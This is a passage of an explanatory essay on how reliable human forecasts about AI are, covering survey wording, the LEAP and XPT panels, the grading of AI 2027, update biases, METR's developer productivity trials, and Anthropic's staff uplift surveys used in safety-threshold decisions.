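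The curve fitting has a more obvious fault, but it matters less. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. The squared-error rule makes the fit worse because, like the Brier score, it gives too little weight to errors near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the curves fit extremely badly. But when he replaced them with curves that match all three answers exactly, the group forecast barely changed.

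One objection to combining the tasks and occupations forecasts is that the result, 2073, is a forecast of neither. If respondents understood the questions differently, averaging their answers doesn't produce a better estimate of anything. Adamczewski replies that the published forecasts already mix fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are also far apart, so a strict objector would have to separate those too. This is a fair point about consistency, but it could equally be a reason to publish all four forecasts side by side, with a combined figure for people who need one.

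Adamczewski's advice on presenting the result is easier to accept. He recommends giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single year. He would also show how much the researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Some of this spread comes from the wording, because the figure pools people who answered different questions. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

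### Did LEAP's scenarios pull forecasts upwards?

A forecasting question can also describe possible futures and ask which is most likely. In 2025, the LEAP panel considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the scenario in between.

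*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the choice of scenarios biased the answers. It objects that even the slow scenario requires considerable progress, which leaves people who expect less without an option that describes their view. The descriptions may also persuade others that considerable progress is the minimum to expect. If so, the survey would overstate how much AI progress experts expect by 2030.

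The institute replies that the question asks only which scenario matches best, so a person who expects almost no progress can put everything on the slow scenario without believing every detail of it. It also considers its respondents sophisticated enough to handle the question. This defence is logically sound, but experts can understand a question and still be anchored by it. The critics, however, have shown only that the question could have anchored people. To find out whether it did, the institute would have to add a scenario with much less progress for a random half of the panel and see whether the share for the rapid scenario falls.

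The panel's other forecasts offer a weak check on whether the scenarios raised the answers. The median expert's 2026 forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI before 2039 (a quarter of the 80% chance that it arrives by 2100). This is less than the 23% for the rapid scenario by 2030, even though that scenario also seems to require roughly human-level ability or better. Such a gap would be expected if the scenarios had raised the answers. But the 23% is not an ordinary probability, and it is an average, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the 20% comes from a median.

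The institute did accept a separate criticism, that it should not have reported the answers as plain probabilities of the scenarios. Choosing the closest of three descriptions is different from saying that the description will come true. The question had also asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

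The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability that the scenario will be the panel's most common choice. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will still see it as rapid. Asked for the expected share, this expert should answer 25%, despite giving almost no chance to the rapid scenario being the most common choice. Another expert might think there is a 25% chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid and a 75% chance that nobody will. This expert should also answer 25%, but that answer reflects a real chance of rapid progress.

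The correction makes the published figures match the question. It doesn't show whether the scenarios anchored the answers, because the panel read the scenarios before giving any numbers.

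## Have forecasters expected too much or too little of AI?

Changing the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades, but it doesn't show which answer is nearer the truth. Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to check some of them against outcomes. In 2022, forecasters clearly expected too little of AI on tests. Since then, forecasters have erred in both directions.

### The 2022 tournament

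The clearest underestimates come from the XPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on 38 questions that have resolved so far. Three concerned AI's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

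| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four failures probably share a cause, which is the same advances in language models. If the outcomes were independent, their probabilities could be multiplied, and the superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of 65. If the outcomes depended entirely on one development, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. At those values,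 the results would favour the experts by a factor of less than four.

The experts' advantage also disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

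Other evidence from those years points to underestimation. Sarma and colleagues review contests held between 2021 and 2023 in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI performance on benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that both groups guessed too low in these contests, but says the experts were further off. It adds that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

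### Forecasts made since late 2024

More recent forecasts have a mixed record. The table below draws on three groups. In a survey around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with events. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The team behind it graded its own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The LEAP experts' forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's timelines update and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

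| Forecasters | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Machine-learning research tasks, RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Survey | Very hard mathematics, FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Survey | Fixing software faults, SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Survey | Simple computer tasks, OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
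| Survey | Cybersecurity contests, Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Survey | Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slightly low |
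| *AI 2027* | OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too early |
| LEAP, late 2025 | Best score in 2026 on hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% | at least 33% | Too low |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

The LEAP experts made their least accurate forecasts on the programming problems. They did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

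*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. Its authors estimate that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace they had described, so a development they allotted a year would take about 18 months. Part of the shortfall is in how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explains in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this item scores so badly more because the authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed than because of slow growth since.

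### Test scores or real-world effects?

A popular explanation for these mixed results is that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how soon it will matter outside them. The XPT results and the LEAP forecasts fit the first half, while the speed-up of AI research and public concern about technology fit the second.

But revenue is a real-world effect, and forecasters underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third out of the 421 people in the survey, scored her own answers and found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. She points out that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom. *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on a benchmark and slightly too little revenue.

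When a forecast was made and who made it seem to matter at least as much. People who answered the survey at the end of 2024 had seen several years of benchmark surprises. Most of them found it through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and many expected human-level AI within a few years. Such a group is unlikely to have set its benchmark forecasts too low out of general scepticism. LEAP's panel is broader, and its experts' forecasts were still too low a year later.

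Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects are harder to forecast because there is less good data to extrapolate from. This would explain why the table shows large errors in both directions rather than a tendency to expect too much.

### Which forecasts get scored?

Scoring forecasts of dates too early can make them look too pessimistic even if they are balanced overall. Suppose researchers name a year for each of 20 milestones, and someone checks a few years later, before most of those years have come. Nearly all the milestones reached by then will have come sooner than forecast, because any that are running late have not been reached yet.

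The full list of milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers gives no sign that they expected too little of AI. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that the forecasts implied about 3.9 milestones would be reached by the start of 2022. Only two were, a difference within the range of chance. Some individual milestones did come earlier than forecast. Researchers had given even odds that AI would beat top poker players by mid-2021 and the human benchmark on Atari video games by late 2033, but AI did so in 2019 and 2020 respectively. When researchers were asked again about Atari in late 2019, about six months before AI reached the benchmark, they still said 2024.

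Benchmark questions can favour high outcomes too. A reader of the institute's post on LiveCodeBench Pro notes that the hard set contained only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points. The best models had each solved one before GPT-5.2 solved five. Unlucky runs don't offset lucky ones, because the question resolves on the best score of the year. The experts should have allowed for this, but some of their error may come from misjudging how such questions work rather than from misjudging AI.

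The grade for *AI 2027* also depends on grading choices. The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, largely because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the speed in *AI 2027*'s model, but at 0.66 times the speed in the graph originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph. In a later re-evaluation, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at about 70–90% of the predicted pace.

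It is unclear whether the scenario should count as a forecast of the expected date. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers have since confused the authors' most likely dates with their medians. The two differ because AI could arrive decades after the most likely date but only a few years before it, so someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still think AI will probably arrive later.

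### Do forecasters revise too little?

A series of forecasts can show bias before the event is settled. A rational forecaster may change their mind often, but should not be able to predict the direction. If someone who says 40% today expects to say 50% next month, they already have a reason to say 50%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each is:

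pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ | what is known at time t].

Forecasters who take in news too slowly break this rule. They revise their forecasts partway when the news arrives and the rest of the way later, so the first revision can be used to predict the second.

A run of revisions in one direction isn't enough to show that forecasters were biased. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If a year passes without it, the chance for the remaining nine years is 37%. The original forecast was still unbiased, because it equals the probability-weighted average of the possible forecasts a year later (5% × 100% + 95% × 37% = 40%). But there is a 60% chance that the event doesn't happen within the ten years, and in that case an unbiased forecaster will revise downwards ten times in a row. For the same reason, a forecaster can reasonably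 push back the expected date of AGI every year that it doesn't arrive.

In AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, AI researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task has moved earlier three times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Having thousands of respondents doesn't make this much stronger evidence, since they all read the same news. Each survey also has largely different respondents, so the series can't show whether any one person was slow to update.

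In 2019, Zhang and colleagues went back to the people who had answered the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. The group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the shift could be chance.

The 2019 survey's larger sample of new respondents is more suggestive. Compared with the 2016 survey, these researchers gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034 instead of 2059, and dated strong performance in a university mathematics competition 29 years earlier. They did so even though the 2019 question required AI to have achieved each milestone publicly, not just be capable of it. But their date for human-level AI was 2060, almost the same as the 2058 given in 2016. Perhaps they had good reason to think that novels and competitions are weak evidence of general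 ability. Or perhaps they had noticed the progress but not yet taken it into account in forecasting human-level AI, which researchers did in 2023. Only the second explanation would mean they revised too little, and one episode isn't enough to tell which is right.

LEAP should eventually provide a better test because it questions the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026 it repeated a question for the first time, asking panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are level 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

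About 74% of people ended within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Roughly 40 people rose and 29 fell by that much, and chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in five, although the averages also include many smaller moves. The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. If they narrow it again next time, that would begin to suggest they had been revising their forecasts too slowly. There have been only two rounds, so nobody can yet check whether one revision predicts the next.

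Medians on the forecasting site Metaculus change far more often, so there are more revisions to study. But people join and leave, so a median can drift even if every individual revises correctly. In an older analysis, Metaculus found that its forecasts on resolved AI questions clearly beat simple baselines, with a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, where answering 50% every time scores 0.25. That doesn't show whether its dates for AGI move too slowly.

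Some forecasters have reversed direction. The *AI 2027* team pushed their dates back during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo then brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. These forecasters don't seem to be drifting slowly in one direction, and they might even be overreacting to recent news, but a couple of revisions can't establish either.

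### Anchoring on the past and misjudging growth

Anchoring could explain why some forecasts of AI are too low, and the survey's revenue question gives the best chance to see how much. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure shown. Multiplying the correct figure by the same amount would have given $21.8 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error in proportional terms.

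Some respondents may have misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole year, when it asked for the final month's revenue multiplied by 12. Cotra misread it this way, but she thinks it made little difference because she got her $17 billion forecast by multiplying the starting figure. Anyone who used that method would have carried over the error in the starting figure, whichever kind of revenue they thought it measured.

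A starting figure doesn't always make forecasts too low. Early respondents to the same survey saw a best score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, while later ones saw about 72%, because OpenAI had announced a stronger model in between. Some respondents explicitly reasoned from the lower figure, but the median forecast was still too high.

Relying on past levels is also different from relying on past rates of growth. A forecaster who stays close to the last score will underestimate anything that is growing quickly, but one who extends the trend may do well. In the XPT, individuals did worse on average than a rule that continued the current trend, and even the median of all participants didn't beat it, although the rule benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities. The survey's respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench. Based on their explanations, Epoch AI thinks many of them ignored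 the trend and argued from how hard the benchmark seemed. Those respondents would have done better to rely more on past rates.

Using the wrong past rate can make a forecast very inaccurate, though. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander on an earlier model of Cotra's, which estimated when advanced AI would arrive. The model assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had rounded the rate down, and she had relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task that was already easy, where most of the quick gains were gone.

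Even people who estimate a growth rate correctly may misjudge where it leads. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying, often by assuming it grows by the same amount each year. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons allow a rough check for this bias. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but gave 2030 as the date by which it had an even chance of reaching 8 hours.

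| If the horizon | It passes 8 hours around |
| --- | --- |
| keeps doubling at the rate experts expected for 2026 (every 7 months) | September 2027 |
| grows by the same number of hours per month as they expected for 2026 | September 2028 |
| follows the median expert's forecast | 2030 |

The superforecasters' date of 2028 is about what a straight-line extrapolation would give, and the experts' date is later still. Exponential growth bias could explain this, but there are also sound reasons to give a late date. Experts may expect progress to slow, or doubt that METR will have enough long tasks to measure an 8-hour horizon. The medians for the two questions may also come from different people. A survey could test for the bias by showing half the panel the same history on a logarithmic chart, where steady doubling is a straight line.

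The bias also doesn't fit the other errors well. People who underestimate exponential growth should not have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, though a score that can't exceed 100% has to level off eventually. *AI 2027* predicted rapid growth, which the bias doesn't explain well either.

### Hopes, fears and careers

Wishful thinking would show up as a link between what people want and what they predict. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this among 289 researchers. They asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, on a five-step scale from extremely bad to extremely good, and compared the answers with when the researchers expected it to arrive. Each step towards the good end went with an expected wait about 3% shorter, which was not statistically significant. The format of the question had a far larger effect on the expected date.

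This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that hope has little effect on when researchers expect AI to arrive. However, expecting a good outcome isn't quite the same as wanting AI soon, since a researcher may expect great benefits and still prefer to wait. The average effect could also be near zero because opposite errors cancel out, if hope leads some people to give earlier dates and fear leads others to do the same.

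Groups tell a different story from individuals. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the groups that were more positive about AI also expected it sooner:

| | Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Even odds of 8-hour tasks by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| Experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 |

Wishful thinking could produce this pattern, but so could greater knowledge of AI. People who follow AI closely have seen more of what it can do, which may both impress them more and lead them to expect the next step sooner. The three groups differ in so many ways that comparing them can't separate these explanations.

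The XPT's errors are also ambiguous. Participants overestimated clean technology and underestimated AI, as someone hoping for a safer world might. But the experts, who were more worried about AI, were also more accurate on the four AI questions. If fear distorted their short-term forecasts, it didn't make them worse than those of the less worried group. In the survey of 421 people, most of whom were also worried about AI, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

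Professional incentives could matter more for the heads of AI companies, who have products to sell and investors to attract. *Introducing LEAP* reports that they expect considerably more progress than the median expert. They may also know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found such companies. Anthropic, for example, has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%. If Anthropic's forecast turns out to be wrong, that won't show whether it came from salesmanship or sincere belief.

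Below the level of company heads, there is little sign that commercial interests bias forecasts. In the LEAP panel, the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists don't differ systematically. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, academics gave somewhat later dates than other researchers, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why nobody can score optimism about extinction

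Some forecasts about AI risk can already be checked. At the end of 2024, survey respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three questions. Three decisions by one company are too few to show that forecasters were optimistic about safety, and a higher risk level reflects a judgment about what a model could do rather than harm it has caused.

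Forecasts of human extinction from AI cannot be tested by comparing them with the outcome, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to make the comparison. Any score that people live to calculate will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest probability, even if that forecast was recklessly optimistic.

If AI causes no existential catastrophe by 2100, that would be only weak evidence for the sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration. They gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by a factor of just 1.25.

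Accuracy on the resolved XPT questions does not offer a way round this, because the institute found that its correlations with participants' estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

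## How reliable are human estimates inside AI evaluation reports?

Some human estimates about AI concern work that people have just finished, so researchers can check them within months. Reports on new AI models rely on such estimates, for example of how much a model speeds up the company's staff, or how long a person would take to complete the tasks in a test. In the best check so far, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

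### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR published this trial in July 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced software developers and proceeded as follows:

1. Each developer listed bug fixes and features they planned to work on, in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.
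2. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.
4. They did the work and recorded their time, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have to use AI. They defined every task before a coin flip decided whether AI was allowed, so producing more code or splitting a job into smaller pieces would not have made AI look more useful.

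The researchers estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. Including F corrects for the tasks in the AI group being slightly harder by chance.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
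| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The outside experts' estimates were furthest off, even though the researchers offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

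The developers forecast too much benefit from AI overall, but they had some idea of where it would help. The more time they expected AI to save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and they saw no slowdown on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time.

### Why hindsight did not correct the error

No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so afterwards developers knew how long a task had taken with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken without it.

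Their own records could have warned them. The developers spent about 490 hours on the 246 tasks, and the raw average was 34% higher with AI. From these figures one can work out roughly how long the tasks took and compare that with the forecasts:

| | Average forecast | Average time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks done without AI | 106 minutes | about 100 minutes |
| Tasks done with AI allowed | 87 minutes | about 135 minutes |

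On average, the developers' forecasts were about right for work without AI and far too low for work with it. For the tasks in the second row, they had also forecast 116 minutes without AI. For AI to have saved 20%, as they believed, these tasks would have had to take about 170 minutes without it (135/0.8), nearly 50% longer than they had forecast. Perhaps they concluded that the tasks were harder than expected, which is natural when work overruns.

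The developers recorded their working time accurately but still misjudged how much time they had saved, so bad timekeeping doesn't explain the error. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the times the developers reported.

Work with AI may also have felt quicker because it was easier. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and idling. Some said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Imperfect memory may have affected the estimates too, because the exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. Developers may also have anchored on their original forecast of 24%, which is close to their later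 estimate of 20%. Every developer made a forecast, so the trial has no comparison group for testing this.

The misjudgment may have caused some of the slowdown, because people who think a tool is helping will keep using it on tasks where it slows them down. Developers who noticed the problem could have stopped using AI.

### Does the slowdown still hold?

The 19% figure comes from developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew extremely well, so it does not show the effect of AI today. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

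| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. They probably understate the benefit, because developers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of the people who disliked working without AI.

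Even measured task times have become less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

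*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time. This fits the first trial, in which people were better at telling where AI helps than how much it helps. The highest estimate for an individual developer was a 25% speed-up, which is likely to be too high because it is the largest of many noisy estimates.

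METR knows of no other study that has compared surveyed and measured gains for the same people and the same quantity. The evidence for the gap of about 40 percentage points therefore comes from 16 people using tools that are now old. The gap is a good reason to doubt what people report about their own productivity, but subtracting 40 points from a 2026 survey would not reliably correct it.

### What do laboratories' staff surveys measure?

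AI companies publish a report known as a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's cards have included surveys of its own staff. METR counts the respondents, and the cards give the answers:

| Model | Respondents | Reported productivity with AI, compared with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | fewer than 20 | median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fewer than 20 | median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
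| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | geometric mean about 4x |

Surveys this small give imprecise results. In a separate survey of 18 staff about Mythos Preview, one person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who agreed could be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Four others gave the model an even chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with respondents, as they did for the previous model after such discussions. These discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but if an employer queries only the answers that would make its model look dangerous, the corrections will only lower the estimates.

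The wording is a bigger problem. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the complaint is that Anthropic had not published the question behind the 4x figure. "Productivity uplift" could mean several things:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to make up for losing AI
- how many times larger the company would have to be to make up for losing AI
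- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work can differ enormously from how much it increases the value of that work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by that week's work, the academic is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would not have built the website by hand, and it may be worth very little.

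Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff as productive as if they worked about 1.55 times as fast at everything. The guess comes from outside the company, and given its low confidence it can't show that the staff were wrong. It mainly shows how much informed people's estimates can differ when nobody has settled the definition.

The highest answers deserve the most suspicion. In its survey of technical workers, METR examined seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more measures of value. It could see the public work of two of them and is confident both overstated their gains. Two more described abilities that METR doubts AI agents have. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspects the value of that work had grown less than the quantity. The other two gave too little information to judge.

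In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff made several claims that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind, for instance because the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

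### From a survey answer to a safety threshold

Anthropic uses these surveys in deciding whether a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, which it describes as two years of progress in one. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not, mainly because of its Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgment that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. But the company's index of model capabilities had also begun rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the trend is split, so Anthropic had to explain why AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It cited the survey and argued that a 4x gain in productivity produces less than a 2x gain in progress, because research also needs computing power.

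Redwood Research offers a formula for this step. If staff work X times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve X^0.55 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so progress speeds up by

(2/3)·X^0.55 + 1/3.

The exponent of 0.55 is itself a judgment, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too.

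| Staff work as if | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 times as fast | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4 times as fast | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |

If the true uplift is 1.55x, the model is far below the threshold whichever exponent is right. If it is 4x, whether the model reaches the threshold depends on the exponent. Anthropic estimated that 2x progress would require about 40x uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. The formula gives 5.3x with the middle exponent and only 21x with the lowest, so Anthropic must have either used a very different model of progress or doubted that the survey measured this kind of uplift.

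Converting uplift into progress also reduces some apparent contradictions. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, while the median employee surveyed for that month's Opus 4.6 reported 2x. The formula converts 2x uplift into about 1.3x progress, which is much closer to Amodei's figure but still higher.

Anthropic's most direct evidence that AI had not caused the faster progress came from interviews, in which the people responsible for the advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. That answer also requires judging what would have happened without the tool, which METR's developers got wrong. These researchers could instead have underestimated AI's help, since they may prefer to credit themselves. Outside reviewers were better placed than readers to check the claim, because Anthropic gave them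 more detail than it published.

### Could "2x" be an anchor?

The number two appears often in this field. It is Anthropic's threshold and was the median answer in both Opus surveys. In the exit survey for its first trial, METR told developers to enter 2 if AI had made them "2x faster", 0.5 if 2x slower and 1 if it had made no difference.

Questions like this may pull answers towards 2x, but this is only a hypothesis. The trial gives it little support, because developers estimated a time saving of only 20%, or working 1.25 times as fast, and the example of a slowdown may have offset the example of a speed-up. Rounding could also produce a median of exactly 2x, since someone who thinks the figure is 1.7 or 2.3 will probably write 2.

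A company could easily test for anchoring by varying the example in its survey question. Half of the staff would read "if AI made you 1.2x faster, put 1.2" and the other half "if AI made you 5x faster, put 5". If the medians were 1.5 and 2.5, the anchoring index would be (2.5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1.2), or 0.26. Nobody seems to have run this test, and unless companies publish their questions, outsiders can't tell whether respondents saw an example number.

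### Counting code instead of asking

Measuring output avoids relying on people's memory. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, works out what this implies about the contributors' total research output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

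Suppose that research output Y depends on the quantity of code C and of everything else E, and that researchers spent a share β of their time on code before AI:

Y = C^β × E^(1−β).

If code grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^β. If half of the time is spent on code, β is 0.5 and output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

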